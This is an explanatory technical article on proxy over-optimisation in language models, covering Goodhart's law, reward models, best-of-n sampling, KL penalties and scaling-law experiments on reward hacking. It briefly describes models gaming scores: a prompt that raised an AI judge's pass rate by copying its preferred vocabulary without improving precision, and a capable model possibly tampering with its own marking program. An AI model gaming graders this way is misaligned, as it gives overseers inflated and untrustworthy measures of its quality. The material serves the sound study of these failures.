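# Proxy over-optimisation and the reliability of aggregate benchmark scores

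## Proxies, true quality and aggregate scores

Proxy over-optimisation happens when people optimise a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal, so heavily that the goal itself stops improving or gets worse. In machine learning, the proxy is usually a score, such as a language model's test result or the number a second model assigns to its answers. The goal is true quality, meaning how well the model does what its users or evaluators want. Nobody observes true quality directly, so developers estimate it from scores. They also use the same scores to decide what to train and which version to release, which can make the scores a worse measure of true quality.

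### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, such as a few hundred mathematics problems and an answer key. Anyone can run it, and results for different models are easy to compare. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, distinguishes a model's score from its underlying capability. People who want a model to file their taxes care whether it can do mathematics, not how it scored on a particular mathematics benchmark.

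Social scientists call a quantity like mathematical ability a construct because it can't be measured directly, as height can. What the construct includes also depends on what the person measuring it wants to know. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) gives the example of a software engineer who wants to know how accurate a model's mathematics will be in one application, and a cognitive scientist who wants to compare the model with human thinking. One test is unlikely to serve both equally well, so "true quality" always means quality for some purpose.

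Because single benchmarks are narrow and fallible, evaluators often combine many of them, called components, into an aggregate score that gives each model one number. One such score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI likens to an IQ test. As Kearns describes the reasoning, individual benchmarks have problems, but with many separate measurements of the same capability, the law of large numbers should improve the estimate.

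### Reward models

A benchmark needs a way to mark answers, but there is no answer key for a poem or a piece of personal advice. Developers instead ask people, or another AI system, which of two answers is better, then train a reward model to predict those choices and give any single answer a score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this as the second of three steps in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The first step is to train a language model that can follow users' questions, and the third is to optimise that model against the reward model's scores.

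The fitting works as follows. Each training example holds a prompt $x$, the answer $y_c$ that the annotator chose and the answer $y_r$ that the annotator rejected. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and the usual statistical model of the choice, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between the two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

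Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong.

Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that nobody should read the raw score as an absolute amount of usefulness. The comparisons also limit what the reward model can learn. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may reward length itself, and keep doing so for answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps.

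### Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and KL divergence

Developers commonly use a reward model's score in two ways. One is best-of-n sampling, in which the developer draws $n$ answers to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats, often many thousands of times. In both procedures, true quality affects the result only through the score.

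Optimisation pressure is a loose name for how hard either method pushes. One can count it in samples or in training steps, but researchers often prefer to measure how far the model's behaviour has moved from where it began. The standard quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Here $Q(y)$ is the probability that the starting model produces answer $y$, and $P(y)$ is the probability after optimisation. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and grows when the optimised model often gives answers that the starting model would rarely have given. An answer that goes from a probability of 1% to 50% contributes $0.5 \log 50$, or about 2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Many developers subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward during training to keep the model close to its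 starting point.

Gao and colleagues calculate the divergence for best-of-n as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This gives 0.64 nats for four samples, about 6 for a thousand and about 10 for sixty thousand, so the divergence grows slowly even when the search is very large. Strictly speaking, the formula is an upper bound, as Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*.

KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing different optimisation methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced a much larger divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation. A model can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises the divergence without affecting either score or quality.

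### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone tries to use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". McIntyre (2000) traces that wording back through the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin.

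A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has the mechanism in it. A model can give three answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy gives the highest score to C, the worst answer. Anyone who checked the proxy against ordinary output would still be satisfied with it, because A and B make up 98% of what the model produces and it ranks them correctly.

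When best-of-n is applied to these numbers, a single draw has an average quality of 0.74. With four draws the average rises to 0.84, because A usually beats B and C seldom turns up. With a hundred draws C turns up 87% of the time and is selected whenever it does, so average quality drops to 0.47. The average proxy score rises throughout, from 0.55 to 0.61 to 0.64. Gao and colleagues measured a rise and fall of this kind with trained reward models.

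Authors differ on how broadly to define over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward, and Wahi likewise identifies it by a rising score and falling quality. A broader definition also includes cases where the score rises and quality stays the same. The broader definition suits benchmarks better, because a ten-point gain without any improvement in quality is enough to mislead readers of the ranking.

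### The tracking assumption

Reading a score as a sign of quality takes an assumption, and it helps to write it down. Let $S_{ib}$ be the score of model $i$ on benchmark $b$:

$$S_{ib} = f_b(q_i) + e_{ib} + h_i$$

Benchmarks can be compared to school exams, with models as the pupils. True quality, $q_i$, is what pupil $i$ can do, and $f_b$ converts it into a mark on exam $b$. This function differs between easy and hard exams, but it should be increasing for both, since a better pupil should get a higher mark.

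The term $e_{ib}$ is component-specific error, a gap between mark and ability on one exam only. If a school drills its pupils on past chemistry papers, their chemistry marks rise by more than their knowledge of chemistry, while their history marks still reflect what they know of history. The term $h_i$ is shared error. If another school teaches exam technique, such as how to rule out wrong options, guess what the examiner wants and decide when to give up on a question, its pupils do better on every exam without knowing more of any subject. (Exam technique would help more on some exams than on others, so a fuller version would give $h_i$ a different weight for each $b$.) Language models can pick up similar habits. Lambert mentions long, confident-sounding answers that score well but are no more helpful, and writing them could raise a model's score with any judge that favours such answers.

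The tracking assumption requires that each $f_b$ is increasing and that the errors $e_{ib}$ and $h_i$ do not depend on what developers trained or selected model $i$ for. Both schools violate the second condition, because their pupils' errors are large as a result of someone trying to raise their marks.

A proxy can contain errors and still rank models correctly. If an exam is marked 5 points too harshly for everyone, the ranking stays the same. Wahi notes that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant gives the wrong numbers but ranks every answer correctly, and optimising it does no systematic harm. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a proxy misspecified only when it fails to preserve the true order of preference. Errors cause harm when they differ between models or answers and optimisation can find them.

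Writing $q_i$ as a single number is also a simplification. Psychologists' factor models, which Kearns applies to benchmarks, allow for several capabilities. They have the form $x = Lf + e$, where $x$ lists the scores, $f$ the capabilities and $e$ the errors, and $L$ records how strongly each score depends on each capability. With only one capability, this is almost the equation above without $h_i$. If mathematics is a separate capability, scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a history quiz.

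*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) looked for this pattern in 56 benchmarks and did not find it among those that claim to measure capabilities such as knowledge or reasoning. Model rankings agreed as strongly across different capabilities as within the same one. One broad ability may drive all the scores, in which case a single $q_i$ is about right, or the scores may have something else in common. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier analyses was largely a stand-in for model size. High correlations between benchmarks can't show which explanation is right, because $q_i$ and $h_i$ both raise a model's scores together.

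### Four ways for a score to be wrong

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same model might get 71 of 100 questions right on one run and 73 on the next. This random noise is the part of $e_{ib}$ that changes with every run, and it shrinks with more runs or more questions.

A faulty test is wrong in the same way each time. If the answer key gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, every model that answers Canberra loses the point, however many times the test is run, until someone corrects the key.

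Leaked questions can distort scores even when the test itself is flawless. If the questions and answers are in a model's training data, the model can reproduce the answers from memory. Evaluators call this contamination, and a developer can cause it unintentionally by collecting text from the web in bulk. Only the contaminated models' scores are wrong, and testing with new, equally hard questions would reveal the error.

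Over-optimisation can occur without a leak. Wahi describes a production system in which an AI judge assessed the written reasons that another model gave for its findings. A revised prompt raised the pass rate on that criterion from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. This is a single incident from Wahi's own earlier work, not a controlled experiment, but it shows how far a score can rise without a matching gain in precision.

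New questions would not have helped there, because answers written under the revised prompt would still have used the judge's vocabulary. Lambert draws a similar distinction between overfitting and over-optimisation. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model has improved on the proxy, even on new examples, but the proxy is not quite the same as the goal. Gao and colleagues instead treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law.

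In practice the four mix. A mistake in an answer key does not distort a ranking until some model learns to reproduce it. Noise becomes bias when a developer tests many versions of a model and publishes only the highest score, which amounts to best-of-n with the leaderboard as the proxy. Kearns cites evidence that selective reporting by commercial developers has distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes.

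Two questions remain open. The first is how large the gap between score and quality becomes under optimisation, how it grows with optimisation pressure, and whether quality only lags behind the score or actually falls. The second is how combining many scores affects that gap. Epoch AI warns that its own index can overestimate models whose developers optimise for certain benchmarks. If each developer optimises for a different benchmark, the errors might mostly cancel in a broad enough average. It is much less clear why they would cancel if all developers train their models in general test-taking techniques that raise scores across benchmarks.

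## Why selecting on an imperfect score overstates quality

In an auction, each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest estimate usually wins. Even if the bidders are right on average, the winner has probably guessed too high and will overpay. Economists call this the winner's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in best-of-n sampling. The more answers a developer draws, the more likely it is that the top-scoring one ranks first because its quality was overestimated.

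The harm from selecting on an imperfect score depends on the kind of errors it contains. Some errors only make the winner look better than it is, while others make its actual quality fall as selection gets stricter.

### Quality plus random noise

The simplest model of an imperfect score is $S = q + e$, where $q$ is quality and $e$ is noise that has nothing to do with quality. If both follow a normal distribution, Gao and colleagues show that the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

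$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid S = s] = \mathbb{E}[q] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[q] - \mathbb{E}[e]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

When an answer scores far above average, only a fraction of its lead is likely to be real. That fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality.

Suppose each score is the sum of quality and noise, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variances of 1 and 0.5. Scores then have a variance of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.22. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring of 100 answers has an expected score of 3.07. Quality accounts for 1/1.5, or two thirds, of the variance in scores, so that answer's expected quality is two thirds of its expected score, or 2.05. The other 1.02 is noise, which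 averages zero across all answers but tends to be positive in the top-scoring one because positive noise makes an answer more likely to get the highest score.

| Answers drawn | Expected score of the winner | Expected quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.88 | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 3.07 | 2.05 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 3.97 | 2.65 | 1.32 |

The overstatement keeps growing, but so does expected quality, which is always two thirds of the score. With this kind of noise, stronger selection never lowers expected quality. The noise also reduces quality by less than the overstatement. From 100 draws, a developer who could see quality directly would get 2.51, only 0.46 more than by selecting on the noisy score.

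*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest kind of error to overcome, since Bayes' rule corrects it. In the example, the correction multiplies the winning score by two thirds. The corrected score doesn't overstate the winner's quality on average, but the same answer still wins unless some answers have noisier scores than others. The same formula applies to an average of several scores if $\mathrm{Var}(e)$ is replaced by the variance of the average's error.

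Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking, and the constant cancels in the formula through the $\mathbb{E}[e]$ term. If the scorer adds 5 points to every answer, the expected score of the top-scoring answer out of 100 rises to 8.07, but its expected quality stays at 2.05.

An offset that applies to only some answers can change which one the developer selects, and a large offset does the most damage when it is rare. Suppose a judge adds 5 points to every answer with bullet points, which have nothing to do with quality. If half of a hundred answers have them, the developer still gets the best of about fifty, so little is lost. If only one has them, the developer usually gets that answer, good or bad.

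### Errors with heavy tails

Suppose a marking program is exact for 999 answers in 1,000, but a bug gives the remaining one a random bonus of between 100 and 10,000 points, whatever its quality. If quality again has mean 0 and variance 1, the highest-scoring of 10 answers has an expected quality of 1.52, and the highest-scoring of 100 has 2.27. With 1,000 answers this drops to 1.19, and with 10,000 it is almost exactly 0. The bug rarely affects a small search but nearly always affects a large one, where the size of the bonus then determines which answer scores highest.

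A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. When a light-tailed score is very high, quality and error have usually both contributed. If the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score most likely comes from an ordinary answer with a very large error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. They keep only answers that score above a threshold and ask what happens to quality as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, expected quality approaches the average for all answers. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is lighter than any exponential, expected quality rises without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit.

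*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when a score's error follows a power law and has a thicker tail than quality does, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scores.

A KL penalty may not help against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the starting model gives a certain answer once in 100 million tries, and a scoring fault gives that answer 10,000 points. Training the model to give it once in 1,000 tries raises the average score by 10, with a KL divergence from the starting model of only about 0.01 nats. The other 999 answers are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, the average score can rise by any amount with arbitrarily small KL divergence.

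They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on the language model Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, as were the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random text. Starling's scores for random text were harder to classify. A deliberate search for text that Starling would score too highly found only modest gains, on text that a language model would almost never write. Producing the best of this text 1% of the time would take about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are also light-tailed.

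Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality can't produce the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that the errors are related to quality, so whatever pushes a score too high may also make the answer worse. They allow that the reward models in the earlier experiments may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones.

### Errors that depend on quality

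The three-answer example in the previous section had this kind of error. The answer with the most inflated score was also the worst, so hard selection pushed quality below its starting average rather than just back to it.

Errors can make selected answers look better than they are even if the errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example that amounts to a judge who marks very good and very bad answers exactly but is erratic about middling ones. Quality has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, "middling" means between −1 and 1, and the judge's errors on middling answers have a standard deviation of 2. Answers that score at least 1 have an average quality of 0.74, but those that score at least 5 average below 0.4. This is because about 1 answer in 190 is a middling one that scores at least 5 through the judge's error, while only about 3 in 10 million deserve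 such a score.

As the bar rises further, average quality climbs towards 1, the top of the middling range, because the better middling answers need less luck to get over it. Kwa and colleagues state that average quality tends to 0, but correcting this does not change their conclusion that an unbiased score is not enough to make hard selection safe.

### Valued features missing from the score

A score can also measure everything it covers exactly and still omit something people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a system with limited resources and several features that all contribute to utility, their term for what the user wants. The proxy counts only some of those features. Their first theorem is that if the optimisation converges, every uncounted feature ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could raise the proxy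 by reducing that feature slightly and increasing a counted one, so the optimisation would not be finished.

Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

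Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, and that nothing can go below zero:

| Stage | Revenue, engagement | Diversity, well-being | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Part of the way | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first, because the system initially gave too little weight to revenue and engagement. After the halfway point, each gain causes a loss that outweighs it. Nothing here is random, so measuring revenue and engagement more precisely would not help.

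Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when a loss is certain. Their condition is that the possible states above any given level of utility form a closed and bounded set, which means that endless gains in one feature can't make up for endless losses in another. Optimisation will then push utility below any given level, however low, if a feature the proxy leaves out can fall far enough.

The result holds only if there is a trade-off between what the score measures and what it leaves out. A coding benchmark that counts only passed tests doesn't measure whether people can read the code. Training on test results will make code less readable if shortcuts pass more tests for the same effort, but it would put no pressure on readability if readable code were just as easy to write.

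### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy can fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines all four.

Regressional Goodhart comes from an imperfect correlation between proxy and goal, as in the noise model above. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 500 questions, and each version would get 70% right in the long run. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so the best of the 20 would average nearly 74% if the results were independent. Similar models tend to miss the same questions, so in practice the best score would exceed 70% by less.

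Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves into a range where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose 3% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong. A rise from 60% to 80% probably reflects better answers, but a rise from 97% to 99% can only come from reproducing the key's mistakes. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers the extremal kind harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. More data from the ordinary range would not reveal the problem. Gao and colleagues expect extremal effects to be the main reason quality fell in their experiments, since optimisation produced answers unlike those they had trained the reward models on.

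In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. Models that know a lot of trivia may also reason well, because more training improved both. A developer who then trains a model on trivia will raise its quiz score but may not improve its reasoning. Gao and colleagues give a similar example about length. Informative answers tend to be long, but training a model to write longer answers doesn't make them more informative.

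Adversarial Goodhart is the deliberate gaming of a proxy. A company might train its model on reworded questions from a leaderboard that its customers follow, or a capable model might tamper with the program that marks its work. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to use such strategies and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

The categories overlap. Answer length is an example of causal Goodhart if length never improved answers, and of extremal Goodhart if it improved them only up to a point.

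### The shape of the curve under best-of-n

In best-of-n, these mechanisms affect quality through one relationship: how quality changes from the lowest-scoring answers to the highest. Rank all the answers that a model might give by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let $q(u)$ be the average quality at rank $u$. The expected quality of the best of $n$ is then

$$Q(n) = \int_0^1 q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

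The factor $nu^{n-1}$ is the probability density of the winner's rank. With one draw every rank is equally likely. The winner's average rank is 0.91 with ten draws and 0.99 with a hundred, so a larger $n$ gives more and more weight to the very top of the ranking. Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible results:

| Quality as more answers are drawn | Typical cause |
|---|---|
| Steady gain | Higher-scoring answers are better throughout |
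| Rise, then fall | Higher-scoring answers are better, except near the top |
| Immediate fall | Higher-scoring answers are worse throughout |
| Fall, then rise | Higher-scoring answers are worse, except near the top |

They call the last one "reward grokking". It could happen if a judge rates confident guesses above admissions of ignorance, but correct proofs above both.

Wahi gives a numerical example of two of these shapes, in which a model can give five answers with an average quality of 0.31. One proxy overrates two poor answers that together make up 4% of the output. Under best-of-n, quality rises to 0.68 with eight draws, falls to 0.29 with a hundred, and approaches 0.10 as the number of draws grows. A second proxy overrates a worthless answer that makes up half of the output, and quality falls to 0.18 with only two draws. Quality also rises with rank among the low-scoring answers in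 this case, but the overrated answer is so common that selection never benefits from this rise.

Khalaf and colleagues also produced the rise and fall with text from a language model. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and used a proxy that matched true reward except at the top of the ranking, where higher scores meant lower quality. Even when the mismatch affected only the top 5%, a softer selection rule achieved a reward about 10% higher than best-of-n from around 50 draws onwards. With 50 draws, the chance that at least one lands in the top 5% is 92%. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

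The theorem that Khalaf and colleagues state would rule out any shape beyond these four, for any quality measure with an upper and lower limit. That is too broad. Suppose quality is 1 for answers ranked between 0.5 and 0.9 and for those above 0.999, and 0 for all others. The expected quality of the best of $n$ is then

$$Q(n) = 0.9^n - 0.5^n + 1 - 0.999^n$$

This rises from 0.40 to 0.61 with three draws, falls to about 0.05 with 50, and rises again to 0.63 with 1,000. The four shapes are the only possible ones if quality changes direction at most once as rank increases. If it changes direction more than once, neither a fall nor a gain proves whether further selection would be harmful or safe.

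### Why an unhackable proxy is so rare

One might hope for a proxy that nobody could over-optimise, whatever method they used. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define this precisely. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a language model is one example. If $J_1(\pi)$ is a policy's expected true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected proxy reward, the pair is hackable when there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

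$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If no such policies exist, the proxy is unhackable, and an improvement on the proxy can never reduce true reward.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if cleaning each room is all-or-nothing. This proxy gives no credit for cleaning the kitchen, but switching to a set of rooms with a higher proxy score never reduces the value to the owner.

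That changes if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time is worth 0.5 on both measures. Always cleaning only the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner and 0 on the proxy, so the two measures rank these policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when every random policy is available, some change of policy will raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, unless the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two measures gives every policy the same value. Expected rewards are weighted averages, so they can be adjusted very finely by changing how often each action is taken. If the proxy even slightly overweights one outcome relative to another, some such adjustment will improve the proxy at the expense of the true reward. The result is relevant to language models because they choose their words at random.

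Useful unhackable proxies exist for a finite set of policies. A benchmark might therefore rank ten released models without reversing any pair, but it could still misrank an eleventh, particularly if the developer trained that model towards the benchmark.

The definition counts any possible reversal, however unlikely a developer is to encounter it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it too restrictive and proposes a looser one, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates formally. The looser definition requires the proxy to correlate with true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the model before optimisation. This excludes absurd cases like using the negative of the true reward as a proxy. A proxy that meets this requirement is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy.

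On that definition, the recommendation system above was hacked, since utility started at 16 and ended at 14.1. Independent heavy-tailed errors would not count as hacking, because they only return quality to its starting level. Khalaf and colleagues would count both, since their definition covers any lasting decline from a peak while the proxy keeps rising. The first definition can therefore classify a proxy as not hacked even though optimising it eventually undoes every improvement in quality.

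## How quality rises and then falls when a learned reward model is optimised

In principle, developers can over-optimise almost any reward model, but only experiments can show how soon quality starts to fall. The obvious experiment is to optimise a language model for higher and higher reward and ask people at each stage whether its answers are still improving. But the differences between stages are small, and detecting them would take a great many human judgements. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model in place of the people.

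### The gold-model experiment

This stand-in, the gold model, had 6 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues treated its score as true quality. It also labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, the proxies, which ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score throughout.

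On average the gold score rose and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Single questions were less tidy. One was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? These are some of the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy picked out:

| Answers drawn | Top answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
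| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

A smooth curve appears only after averaging over many questions.

### The fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the average gold score for each method. Both use $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so its square root behaves more like a distance. With the starting model's score set to 0, the formulas are

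$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for best-of-n and reinforcement learning respectively. The coefficients take different values in the two formulas and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues suggest that random noise in the proxy holds $\alpha$ down, and that $\beta$ mostly reflects extremal Goodhart.

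Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted gold scores well for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. They picked it from several candidates because it fitted and extrapolated best, and it can't be right at the start, where its slope is infinite. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

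Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad \text{where } R_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

(One figure caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$. Setting this to zero gives $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, so the peak is at

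$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad \text{where } R_{\text{RL}} = \beta d.$$

Take invented coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n. The peak is at $d = 2$, a divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to about 147 draws:

| Answers drawn | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

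The curve is flat near its peak. A developer who stops at 10 draws still gets 83% of the best possible gain, and one who continues to 1,000 loses only 5% of it. The gain would disappear entirely at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million draws to reach.

The peak for reinforcement learning is much harder to locate from fitted coefficients, because its position depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the peak is at 7.4 nats. If $\beta$ is really 0.4, it is at 20 nats. A developer who made that error in $\beta$ would misjudge the stopping point by a factor of almost three.

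### Larger models, more data and repeated rounds

Larger proxies could be optimised further before quality fell. In the best-of-n runs, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was the same for every proxy size and only $\beta$ fell as the proxies grew. By the formula above, a lower $\beta$ makes the peak later and higher.

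More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons substantially improved the gold score, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to it. Weak evidence also suggested that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that error through size or through data.

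A 6-billion-parameter language model started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to rule out that more capable models exploit the proxy's faults sooner.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate what happens if developers collect fresh comparisons and train a new proxy partway through. Suppose $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, and that the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. The total gain is then

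$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

The new rounds add the extra term, $\beta d\log k$. On these assumptions, four rounds that each stop at their own peak gain four times as much as one round. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to break down when the rounds became too short. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model to supply the preferences.

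### What a KL penalty does

Developers use a KL penalty to try to prevent over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that a larger penalty made the model settle at a smaller divergence but did not change the gold score at a given divergence. The effect on quality was like that of stopping training early, which needs no extra computation.

At a given divergence, the penalty allowed a higher proxy score but not a measurably higher gold score, which made the proxy more misleading. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments. Their training algorithm, PPO, separately limits how far each update can move the model from its recent version. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty did, but they didn't know why.

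Lambert, by contrast, states that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given divergence, although training may need more steps to reach that divergence. A developer with a good way of checking quality could do without the penalty if it only works as early stopping, but no choice of stopping point can replace it if it improves the answers at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues measured the penalty's effect for one size of language model and one size of proxy, and warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings, so it isn't strong evidence against the penalty in general.

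Researchers still choose the penalty largely by trial and error. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tried six values between 0 and 0.2 on two of its models, and reports settings from 0.005 to 0.1 across four models.

### Methods with no separate reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and related methods train a language model on preference comparisons without first training a reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that quality still rises and then falls in much the same way with these methods.

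The reason there is still a proxy lies in how these methods work. If a developer maximises a reward $r$ with a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best possible model gives answer $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. Turning this around gives

$$r(y) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

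Any language model $\pi$ therefore implies a reward, which is high for answers that are more likely under $\pi$ than under the starting model. DPO puts this implied reward into the usual loss for training a reward model, where the constant cancels.

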